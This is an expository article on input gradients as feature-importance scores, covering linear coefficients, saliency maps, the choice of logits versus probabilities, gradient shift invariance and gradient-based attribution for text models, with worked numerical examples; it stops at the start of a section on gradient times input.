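# Input gradients as feature-importance scores and as descriptions of a neural network

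## From the coefficients of a linear model to the gradient of a network

An input gradient is the list of rates at which one output of a model changes as each of its inputs changes. Researchers use these rates to score how much each input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a measurement in a medical record, matters to a neural network's output. The practice dates to at least the early 1990s and goes by several names, including sensitivity analysis, saliency maps and vanilla gradients. The interpretation of these rates as importance scores comes from a much simpler case, the coefficients of a linear model.

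### The coefficient in a linear model

A linear model computes its output as

f(x) = w·x + b = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n + b,

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of coefficients and b a constant. Suppose input i rises by a small amount d while the other inputs keep their values. Every term except the i-th stays where it was, so the output moves by

w_i·(x_i + d) − w_i·x_i = w_i·d.

A linear model might price flats, in thousands of euros, as 3 times the floor area in square metres, minus 8 times the distance to the nearest station in kilometres, plus 50. It prices a flat of 80 square metres, two kilometres from the station, at 274. One more square metre raises the price to 277, while an extra half kilometre lowers it to 270. The absolute value of a coefficient gives the size of the change in price per unit of input, and the sign gives its direction. Distance therefore ranks above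 area, with an absolute value of 8 against 3, but this ranking depends on the units. If distance were measured in metres, the 8 would become 0.008.

The expression w_i·d does not contain x. An extra square metre adds three thousand euros to the predicted price of every flat in the city, and ten extra square metres add exactly ten times as much. One number per input therefore describes the model's response at every x.

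Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) write in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that practitioners regularly inspect coefficients to understand and debug their models. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, adds that a counterintuitive coefficient may indicate overfitting or a bias in the training data, or may be an artefact of correlated features. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can split the weight between them in many ways and still make almost the same predictions. In all these cases the formula w_i·d remains true of the model, but any conclusion about flats becomes doubtful.

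### The gradient as a local coefficient

A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as a single formula,

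f(x) = W^m φ(W^(m−1) φ(… φ(W^1 x + b^1) …) + b^(m−1)) + b^m,

in which each W is a table of weights, each b a list of biases and φ the activation function. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. However many layers there are, the network remains a function of its inputs. A classifier has one raw score, or logit, for each class, and each logit is such a function.

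Without the activation function φ, the weight tables would multiply out into one table and the network would be a linear model. With φ, the network no longer has a single coefficient for each input, and its individual weights don't show how much each input affects the output. The Google post illustrates this with Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, where the weights of the first layer leave out most of the computation and the weights of later layers apply to quantities a person can't interpret.

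The question that the coefficient answered can still be put to the network directly. Start from an input point a, raise input i by d, leave the rest alone, and divide the change in output by d:

[f(a + d·e_i) − f(a)] / d,

where e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For a linear model this ratio equals w_i whatever a and d are. For a network it generally depends on both. Letting d shrink towards zero removes the dependence on d, and the limit is the partial derivative of f with respect to x_i at a, written ∂f/∂x_i(a). The dependence on a remains. The gradient, ∇f(a), is the list of all n partial derivatives at that point.

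From the gradient follows the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a by a linear one:

f(a + h) ≈ f(a) + ∇f(a)·h.

Here h is the list of changes to the inputs. The approximation's error shrinks faster than h. With one input and f(x) = x², the derivative at 3 is 6, so the expansion gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. At x = 3.01 it gives 9.06, and the true value is 9.0601, so making the step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

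It is worth seeing why the gradient, and no other set of slopes, deserves the place of the coefficients. Suppose someone wants a linear function g(x) = v·x + c that matches the network at a. Equal values at a are easy to arrange: for any v at all, setting c = f(a) − v·a does it. So add the demand that the mismatch between f and g vanish faster than the size of the step away from a. Move input i by d. The network's output changes by f(a + d·e_i) − f(a), the linear function's by v_i·d, and the mismatch divided by d is

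[f(a + d·e_i) − f(a)] / d − v_i.

As d goes to zero, this tends to ∂f/∂x_i(a) − v_i, which is zero only if v_i is the partial derivative. Exactly one linear function meets both conditions, and its coefficients are the entries of the gradient. The gradient score of input i is its coefficient in that function, which is the partial derivative of one chosen output with respect to x_i at a given point. Sundararajan and colleagues call gradients the natural analogue of linear coefficients for this reason, and in a linear model the two are equal.

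### Saliency maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this argument to image classification. They had trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, on 1.2 million photographs from 1000 classes. They wanted to rank the pixels of a given image I_0 by their influence on S_c(I_0), the network's score for class c.

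They begin with a linear score, S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c, where I is the image written out as one long list of pixel values. Here the magnitudes of the entries of w_c give the importance of the pixels. The score of a deep network is highly non-linear, so they replace it near I_0 with its first-order Taylor expansion,

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I_0,

and read w as they would read the weights of the linear model. The score S_c is the logit of the class, and differentiating the softmax probability instead can give different results.

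The list w has a signed entry for every colour channel of every pixel. To display it as a picture, Simonyan and colleagues reduce it to one non-negative number per pixel. For a grey-scale image they take the absolute value of each entry, and for a colour image they take the largest absolute value among the pixel's three channels. The resulting array is the saliency map.

Both operations discard information. After the absolute value is taken, the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. The maximum is one of several ways to combine the channels. Sundararajan and colleagues instead sum the absolute values of the three channels, which can rank pixels differently for the same gradient. For example, a pixel with channel derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.5 by the maximum and 0.8 by the sum, while a pixel with 0.3 in every channel scores 0.3 by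 the maximum and 0.9 by the sum.

The method was practical because it required little computation. Measuring the slopes by changing one input at a time and rerunning the network takes at least one extra run per input, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Backpropagation, which also computes the derivatives used in training, works from the output back to the inputs and gives all the partial derivatives of one output in a single pass. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten cropped and reflected versions of each image.

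Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. For small changes, this follows from the Taylor expansion. They also expected such pixels to lie on the object, which does not follow from any formula, and they tested this in a localisation contest. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th as samples of the background. A colour-segmentation algorithm then outlined the object, and they submitted a box around the outline as their answer. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on location labels, reached 29.9%, and their own fully supervised entry from the year before had an error rate of 50.0%. Large derivatives evidently fall on the object often enough to seed a segmentation. But the result also depended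 in good part on the segmentation step, and where an object is in a photograph is a different question from what the network's score depends on.

### Explanation vectors

Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged a predecessor. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had proposed gradients as explanations for classifiers of every kind, and their examples were methods other than neural networks. For a classifier with two classes and a probability function p(x) for the positive class, they define the explanation vector of a point x_0 as

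η(x_0) = ∇p(x) at x = x_0.

In the two-class definition, each entry's sign shows whether raising that feature a little would raise or lower the probability of the positive class, and its absolute value shows by how much. The definition for several classes uses an ideal classifier, which has access to the true class probabilities, and takes the gradient of the probability that the label differs from the class assigned to x_0. A positive entry then means that raising the feature makes the assigned class less probable. The two definitions therefore have opposite signs for any point that a two-class model assigns to the positive class.

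The explanation vector is the gradient of a probability, whereas the saliency map starts from the gradient of a logit and discards the signs that the explanation vector keeps. Those signs matter in the paper's example, which uses Fisher's iris data on the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 150 flowers. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. The explanation vectors showed that *Iris setosa* flowers differ from *versicolor* by having smaller petals, and that *Iris virginica* flowers differ by having larger ones. A single coefficient for petal size could not express both differences, because it has only one sign.

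That iris classifier was a nearest-neighbour method, which assigns each flower the majority label of the training examples closest to it. Its output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful slope. For such classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth approximation and differentiated that instead. They placed a bell-shaped bump on every training point and estimated the probability of a class at x as that class's share of the total height of the bumps there. They chose the width of the bumps so that the approximation's labels agreed with the original classifier's. For a support vector machine (another standard classifier) trained to tell handwritten twos from eights, the approximation's labels differed from the original's on only 2% of the test images.

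But agreement on labels does not guarantee sensible slopes. In an example in the paper's appendix, the bump width that best reproduced the labels produced zero vectors everywhere except near the class boundary. A wider bump gave non-zero vectors that pointed to the other class, but an even wider one made some vectors point in the wrong direction. Neural networks avoid this problem because backpropagation differentiates the network itself.

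Another problem applies fully to networks. A gradient score of zero means that a small change in an input has no first-order effect, but the input may still be relevant. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row along the x1 axis, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at its centre, so the gradient there is zero, even though x1 is the only feature that determines the class. Second derivatives help a little, because they identify x1 as the axis along which the probability curves most, but they don't distinguish left from right.

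### Earlier sensitivity analysis

Engineers had been computing the same derivatives for neural networks since at least the early 1990s, mostly to decide which inputs to drop. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviews several versions, including Ruck's, which adds up absolute derivatives over many points, and Klimasauskas's, which estimates the derivative by moving an input slightly up and down. Zurada (1994), working with Malinowski and Cloete, defined the sensitivity of output k to input i as ∂o_k/∂x_i in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They tested it on a network with four inputs, one of which did not affect the outputs. The derivatives identified that input. A network trained without it reached the same accuracy, but a network trained without a useful input could not learn the data. The approach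 is still in use. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, provide it as a package for the statistical language R. *NNVA* (2019) applies squared derivatives to the 35 parameters of a yeast cell simulation, and *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) recommends sensitivity analysis for feature selection in medicine.

### A network small enough to work by hand

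Consider the network

f(x1, x2) = max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 2) − 2·max(0, x1 − 2·x2).

The network has two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLU units, and one output. The weighted sums entering the units are z1 = 3·x1 + x2 − 2 and z2 = x1 − 2·x2. The units output h1 and h2, and the network outputs f = h1 − 2·h2.

In the forward pass at the input (1, 1), z1 is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and z2 is 1 − 2 = −1. The first unit is active and outputs 2, while the second is inactive and outputs 0, so the network's output is 2 − 2·0 = 2.

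The backward pass starts at the output and multiplies slopes on the way down. Raising h1 by a little raises f by the same amount, so the slope of f with respect to h1 is 1, and with respect to h2 it is −2. Next come the ReLUs. A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where its input is negative. (At exactly zero it has a kink and no slope. Simonyan and colleagues use 0 there.) Multiplying the two slopes for each unit gives the rate at which f responds to the unit's weighted sum:

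| | Weighted sum at (1, 1) | Slope of f with respect to the unit's output | Slope of the ReLU | Slope of f with respect to the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The last step multiplies the right-hand column by the weights that connect the inputs to the units and adds up over the units:

∂f/∂x1 = 1·3 + 0·1 = 3

∂f/∂x2 = 1·1 + 0·(−2) = 1.

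The gradient at (1, 1) is (3, 1). Raising x1 by 0.1 makes z1 equal to 2.3 and z2 equal to −0.9, so the output rises by 0.3 to 2.3, as expected from the score of 3. Near this point, the network equals the linear function 2 + 3·(x1 − 1) + 1·(x2 − 1), which simplifies to 3·x1 + x2 − 2. This is the weighted sum of the first unit, and it equals the network's output exactly while the first unit is active and the second is inactive.

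Zurada writes the same calculation as a product of four matrices, S = O′·W·Y′·V. The matrix V holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, W holds those from the hidden units to the output, and O′ and Y′ hold the slopes of the activation functions. In the example, O′ is 1, W is (1, −2), Y′ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and V has the rows (3, 1) and (1, −2), so the product is again (3, 1). Training has fixed W and V, so in this network a new input can change the scores only through Y′, by switching hidden units on or off.

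At (3, 1), for instance, z1 is 8 and z2 is 1. Both units are now active, so both diagonal entries of Y′ are 1 and the gradient is (3 − 2·1, 1 + 2·2) = (1, 5). The first input, which had the higher score at (1, 1), now has the lower one.

This is also why inspecting the weights alone cannot replace computing the derivative. Olden's method, an older one that Pizarroso and colleagues list, multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. For the example network, that gives 3·1 + 1·(−2) = 1 for x1 and 1·1 + (−2)·(−2) = 5 for x2, whatever the input. These numbers equal the slopes at (3, 1), where every unit is active. At (1, 1), they rank x2 above x1 even though x1 has the larger slope.

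Changing the backward pass also has a disadvantage. The deconvolutional network, an earlier technique for visualising what activates a unit, also sends a signal from the output back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its steps match those of backpropagation except at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the unit was inactive in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network blocks it where the returning signal is negative. At the input (3, 1), the signals that reach the two units are 1 and −2. The deconvolutional rule discards the −2 and returns the vector (3, 1) instead of the true gradient, (1, 5). Wang and colleagues say that this method and a related one, guided backpropagation, have the clear drawback that they cannot show negative influence. The resulting pictures may still be useful, but their values are not slopes of the network's output.

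### The meaning of a single score

A gradient score describes the function that the network computes, and Baehrens and colleagues stress that this function may or may not have captured the true situation. Even a network that predicts accurately can have the wrong derivatives, because two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere and very different slopes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the example network would change its output by at most 0.01 anywhere, but would shift its derivative with respect to x1 by as much as 10 in either direction. Pizarroso and colleagues, following earlier work by Beck, write that any network that predicts the output precisely enough will have the same derivatives, however it was built and trained, which is not true in general. Training may well favour smoother functions than the one in this example, but accurate predictions alone do not show that the derivatives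 are right.

In the example network, the score of 3 for x1 means that at the point (1, 1), with x2 held at 1, the output f rises at a rate of 3 per unit of x1. It does not measure how much of the output's value of 2 is due to x1. The score applies to only one output, so a network with a thousand logits has a thousand gradients at every image. It also applies to only one point, since at (3, 1) the rate for the same input and output is 1.

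## The choice of output and of input units

A gradient score is a rate of change, so its size depends on the unit of the input and on which output the researcher differentiates. As the flat-price model showed, measuring distance in kilometres instead of metres can change the ranking of the features. Classifiers also require a choice of output, because they have several that a researcher could reasonably differentiate.

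### Units of the inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the model

f = 0.0002·income + 0.5·years,

where income is in dollars and years counts the time in the current job. Per unit, years ranks far above income, at 0.5 against 0.0002. But a dollar is a trivial difference between two applicants, and a year in a job is not. If incomes in the lender's data have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars and years one of 3, then a rise of one standard deviation in income adds 0.0002·20,000 = 4 to the score, while the same rise in years adds 0.5·3 = 1.5. Income now ranks first, though the model is the same. Until someone says how many dollars to compare with how many years, the question of which input matters more has no answer.

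The ratio of the two slopes has a fixed meaning. It is 0.5/0.0002, or 2,500, so an extra year raises the score as much as an extra 2,500 dollars. Income ranks first whenever the income step, in dollars, is more than 2,500 times the other step, in years.

The general rule for changing units comes from the chain rule. If u_i = (x_i − m_i)/s_i, then x_i = m_i + s_i·u_i and

∂f/∂u_i = s_i·∂f/∂x_i.

The shift m_i has no effect, and the scale s_i multiplies the score. If m_i is the mean and s_i is the standard deviation, rescaling turns a slope per dollar into a slope per standard deviation. Programmers often standardise inputs before training. Backpropagation to the standardised inputs then already gives slopes per standard deviation, and dividing by s_i recovers the slope per dollar. Two people can therefore get different feature rankings from the same network if one differentiates with respect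 to the raw inputs and the other with respect to the standardised inputs.

Pixels are less of a problem because they all measure brightness on the same scale. Income and years have different units, so someone has to decide which changes count as equal. Scaling by the standard deviation treats a change of one standard deviation in income as equal to a change of one standard deviation in years, so the ranking depends on the dataset. Among applicants whose incomes have a standard deviation of only 5,000 dollars, income's score drops to 1 and years ranks first again.

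Standard deviations are also a poor step for some inputs. A yes-or-no input that is true of 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so in a linear model its standardised score is about a tenth of the effect of switching it from no to yes. The full switch is a more natural step for such an input. For other purposes, the right step might be an instrument's measurement error or the amount by which an applicant could raise their income in a year. In a network, multiplying by the step only converts the units of a local slope, so the output may not change by that amount over a step of 20,000 dollars.

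### Logits, probabilities and their differences

A classifier turns its logits z_1, …, z_n into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

With two classes, the softmax reduces to p_1 = sigmoid(z_1 − z_2), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The difference z_1 − z_2 equals log(p_1/p_2), the log-odds of class 1.

The derivative of p = sigmoid(u) with respect to u is e^(−u)/(1 + e^(−u))², which equals p·(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If p = sigmoid(4x), the chain rule gives a slope of 4·p·(1 − p) with respect to x. This slope is 1 at x = 0 and about 0.000025 at x = 3, where p differs from 1 by only about 0.000006. The log-odds are 4x, so their slope is 4 at both points.

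Both slopes are correct. The probability's slope is tiny at x = 3 because a probability that is already almost 1 has almost no room to rise. The input still matters there, as in Baehrens and colleagues' example of three clusters, since moving x from 3 to −3 would take p from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Using the probability's slope also distorts comparisons between cases. The score at x = 0 is some 40,000 times the score at x = 3, entirely because the classifier is less confident at x = 0.

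For any number of classes, the derivative of p_c with respect to its own logit is p_c·(1 − p_c), and with respect to another logit z_k it is −p_c·p_k. The chain rule then gives the gradients in the table below. The last two columns show them for a two-class model with logits 4x and 0, which has the same probability as before.

| Output | Gradient with respect to the inputs | Slope at x = 0 | Slope at x = 3 |
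|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z_c | ∇z_c | 4 | 4 |
| Probability p_c | p_c·(∇z_c − Σ_k p_k·∇z_k) | 1 | 0.000025 |
| Log-probability log p_c | ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k·∇z_k | 2 | 0.000025 |
| Difference z_c − z_r | ∇z_c − ∇z_r | 4 | 4 |

Taking the logarithm does not prevent the slope from vanishing when the class is nearly certain. The gradients of p_c and log p_c differ only by the factor p_c, which is the same for every input feature at a given point, so they always rank the features identically. This explains a result in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), which compared the two outputs in Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient with respect to that map. The difference was barely visible in the paper's illustrative example, but it did show in a variant that combines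 gradients from a series of interpolated images, where p_c changes from one image to the next.

Between the logit and the probability there is a real disagreement. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a class's probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of other classes, and they wanted to study one class alone. They had in mind a related technique, which synthesises an image that maximises a class score, and the images they got by maximising probabilities were less clear. For heatmaps, Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives an example in favour of probabilities. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM applied to the tiger-cat logit also highlights the dog. Applied to the probability, it does not. Cai proves that the probability heatmap for class c, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, equals

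p_c·Σ_k p_k·(E_c − E_k),

where E_c and E_k are the logit heatmaps of class c and of each other class k. An image region that raises the cat's logit and the dog's logit equally drops out of the difference between them.

The disadvantage is again the vanishing slope. In another of Cai's examples, a network identifies an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10^(−15), and the probability heatmap fails to highlight the animal while the logit heatmap succeeds. Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the logit and the log-probability. There is also a purely algebraic way out. For p_c strictly between 0 and 1, its gradient can be rewritten as

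∇p_c = p_c·(1 − p_c)·(∇z_c − Σ_(k≠c) q_k·∇z_k), with q_k = p_k/(1 − p_c).

The last bracket is the gradient of the log-odds of class c against all the other classes combined. It makes the same comparison between classes as the gradient of the probability, but without the factor that shrinks to zero. In exact arithmetic, the two gradients would give the same map after rescaling, so the axolotl failure probably comes partly from rounding. Single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10^(−15) to 1.

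Publications often leave this choice unstated. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that current methods do not clearly distinguish between explaining logits and explaining probabilities, and that the performance of gradient-based methods varies significantly between the two.

### Adding the same function to every logit

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a more basic objection to logit gradients.

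1. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a number g to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^g, and the factor cancels.
2. The number can vary with the input. Replacing every logit z_i(x) with z_i(x) + g(x), for any function g, leaves all the probabilities unchanged at every x. The predicted classes and the training loss stay the same too.
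3. The gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_i(x) to ∇z_i(x) + ∇g(x). Since g can be any differentiable function, the added term can point anywhere.
4. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability for every possible input and still have completely different logit gradients. So the gradient of a single logit, on its own, may say nothing about how the network tells the classes apart.

A classifier with logits (x1, 0) gives class 1 the probability sigmoid(x1) and ignores x2. Adding 5·x2 to both logits gives (x1 + 5·x2, 5·x2), and the probability of class 1 is still sigmoid(x1). But the gradient of the class 1 logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5), which ranks x2 above x1 even though changing x2 cannot alter either class's probability.

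Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same to the image classifier VGG19. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Unlike other ways of disguising a model's gradients, this modification needs no retraining, and it leaves the probabilities unchanged. On a photograph containing a football, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the ball's logit moved to the top-left corner. So did the heatmap for the class "maze", which had originally highlighted the lines on the grass, and the heatmap for a photograph of a dog. The heatmaps made from probabilities did not change. These few pictures illustrate an algebraic identity, but they do not show how often such shifts occur in unmodified networks.

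Lerma and Lucas point out that training would not remove the shift, because the loss does not depend on it, and they consider it conceivable for one to arise unintentionally. In their formulas, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit z_c is p_c − t_c, where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the final layer's weight vectors at its random starting value, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. An ordinary network's average logit is therefore a more or less random mixture of the last hidden layer's features. It adds something irrelevant to every logit gradient, but probably nothing as extreme as the planted corner detector.

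### The implicit-density hypothesis

If logit gradients can be anything at all, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks so often trace the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also define a model of the images themselves. They set the joint density of an image x and a class i to e^(z_i(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is

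∇z_i(x) = ∇ log p(x | y = i),

the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class i. In this interpretation the shift g(x) acquires a meaning. It makes some images more common and others rarer, in every class alike, without changing how the model sorts them. The hypothesis is that gradients look sensible to the extent that this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

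To test it, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The baseline was trained normally. The score-matching version added a penalty that pushed the logit gradients towards the gradients of the real log-density, and the anti-score-matching version added one that pushed them away. The fourth version penalized only the size of the gradients. To judge the implicit densities, they started from random images, changed them along the gradient of a class's logit to increase that logit, and used a separately trained classifier to identify the results.

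| Version of the network | Accuracy on test images | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then tested the gradients as explanations by replacing the pixels with the lowest scores with the image's mean value and measuring how much accuracy remained. The networks with score-matching and with the gradient-size penalty did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Because some networks might lose less accuracy on altered images, they also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in images shown to the baseline. In this test, the gradients of the two better networks outperformed the baseline's own.

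These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with other explanations. The network with the gradient-size penalty was not trained to model density, yet it produced the most recognisable images, so smoother gradients may be enough. Score-matching was also sensitive to its settings. Raising the strength of an auxiliary penalty from 10^(−4) to 10^(−3) cut the share of recognisable images from 73.39% to 40.72%, well below the baseline. And when another network's gradients identify the unimportant pixels better than the baseline's own do, maps may be scoring well on the test because they show where objects usually are in photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the baseline's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, and they leave open why ordinary training should align it with the data. They advise avoiding logit gradients, or failing that, using them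 only on networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties.

### Outputs that the shift cannot change

There is a simpler reply, which is to differentiate something else. In a difference of two logits, the added function cancels:

(z_c + g) − (z_r + g) = z_c − z_r.

In the small example above, the difference has the gradient (1, 0) before and after adding 5·x2. The gradients of probabilities and log-probabilities also stay the same, because the shift does not affect the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about the loss, which for a single correct class is the negative log-probability. They object to loss gradients for a different reason, using a small, rapid ripple like the sine term added to the example network earlier. A ripple changes the probabilities slightly, whereas shifting all logits equally leaves them exactly the same. The gradient of Cai's sum of logit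 and log-probability still changes by the full ∇g, because the sum contains the logit.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason, but allow that Grad-CAM and similar methods may do better with logits, because probability gradients vanish for confident predictions. A logit difference avoids both problems, but the researcher must choose a rival class, and the gradient depends on that choice. With logits (x1 + x2, x2, 0), the gradient of class 1's logit minus class 2's is (1, 0), while for class 1 minus class 3 it is (1, 1). The second input helps to distinguish class 1 from class 3 but not from class 2. Where no single rival stands out, the researcher can use the log-odds against all other classes, whose gradient weights each rival by its probability.

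### Gradients for text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token cannot change slightly, so the output has no partial derivative with respect to a token. The network's first step replaces each token with its embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Everything after that step varies smoothly with those numbers, so researchers differentiate with respect to the embedding instead. However, nearly all the points around an embedding correspond to no token, so the gradient describes the network's response to inputs that no text could produce.

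The gradient for one token is a list of slopes, one for each number in the token's embedding. To colour a word in a sentence, this list has to be reduced to a single score, as Simonyan and colleagues did with three colour channels. Common choices are the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the length of the vector), the plain mean, and the dot product with the embedding, known as gradient times input. The example below shows these scores for two invented tokens with two-number embeddings.

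| | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (3, −4) | (4, 3) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Token B | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |

Both norms put A first, while the mean and the dot product put B first. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the L2 norm measures the largest change in the output, per unit of embedding change, that a small change in the embedding can cause. The norm discards the direction of that embedding change and, like the absolute values in a saliency map, the sign of the effect. The mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative slopes can cancel. It is also hard to interpret because the axes of an embedding space are largely arbitrary. Rotating the space and adjusting the next layer to compensate would change the mean but not the network's outputs, the L2 norm or the dot product.

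Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested how much the reduction matters. They inserted artificial tokens into three English text-classification datasets so that the tokens determined the label, in some cases alone and in others only in combination or in a certain order. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on test texts containing these shortcuts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the trained models must have relied on the inserted tokens. For BERT, gradients reduced by the L1 or L2 norm ranked the right tokens at the top with a precision of 0.87 to 1.0, while the mean reached only 0.34 to 0.46. For the LSTM, an older type of network, the norms did much worse, with a precision of around 0.5 in most of the tests, so a reduction that works well for one architecture may not suit another.

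In the same experiments, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between logits and probabilities made little difference to plain gradients. This is because their models had two classes and a sigmoid output, so the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by a positive number, p·(1 − p), that is the same for every input unit in a given text. The finding does not apply to a softmax over thousands of tokens.

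### Choices in recent language-model studies

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different outputs and reductions. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), on defending text classifiers against hidden triggers, takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit and reduces it with the L2 norm. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the logit of the next generated token, but takes gradients at the outputs of the attention layers and combines them with attention weights. The shift objection still applies to single logits like these.

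Some studies explain log-probabilities. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer as the output. *ABLE* (2026) does this for each option of a multiple-choice question and reduces the gradients to scores with the dot product. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the token becomes certain, so a few uncertain tokens can dominate the scores for a long answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities without gradients. It scores a prompt token by the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability without that token's information. This compares the token's presence with its absence, so it avoids the problem of relying on small changes to a token.

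Liu and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison of outputs, because they vary the output but use the L2 norm throughout. Their Semantic Scope differentiates the logit of one target token. Their Fisher Scope scores tokens by their effect on the whole predicted distribution. The distance between the old and new distributions is at its minimum, zero, at the current input, so its gradient there is also zero. Fisher Scope therefore uses the second-order term to find the direction in the last hidden layer that changes the distribution most, then measures how strongly each token can move the hidden vector along it. Their Temperature Scope differentiates the length of the last hidden vector, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

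They tested these methods on six language models with one to four billion parameters, using translations from German and passages whose final word depends on distant context. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Fisher Scope produced a larger average fall than Semantic Scope in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, even though only Semantic Scope uses the correct token. The advantage was small, between 0.01 and 0.14, compared with average falls of 0.78 to 1.78 for Semantic Scope and 0.18 to 0.42 for random choice. Part of the reason may be that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the distribution unchanged, so Fisher Scope ignores such a shift, while Semantic Scope counts it as influence.

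## Sensitivity and contribution

The flat-price model has slopes of 3 for area and −8 for distance, and it prices a flat of 80 square metres, two kilometres from the station, at 274 thousand euros. The slopes alone don't show how much each feature contributes to that price. The floor area adds 240 thousand, the distance subtracts 16 thousand, and the constant adds 50 thousand. Area accounts for most of the price, even though distance has the steeper slope.

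The slopes measure sensitivity, which is how much the output changes per small change in one input while the others stay fixed. The 240 and the −16 are contributions. An input's contribution is its share of the output, or of the difference between the output and its value at a reference input, called the baseline. The contributions above use a baseline of zero for both inputs. If the baseline is instead an average flat of 70 square metres, three kilometres out, with a predicted price of 236, this flat's predicted price is 38 higher, of which 30 comes from size and 8 from distance. Changing the baseline moves the contribution of distance from −16 to 8 but leaves its slope at −8.

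One practical advantage of ranking features by contribution is that the ranking doesn't depend on the units. Measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres divides the slope by a thousand and multiplies the distance by a thousand, so the contribution stays at −16. The ranking does, however, depend on the baseline.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

In a linear model with a baseline of zero, the contribution of input i is w_i·x_i. The simplest way to extend this to a network is to put the partial derivative in the place of the coefficient and score each input by

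x_i·∂f/∂x_i(x).

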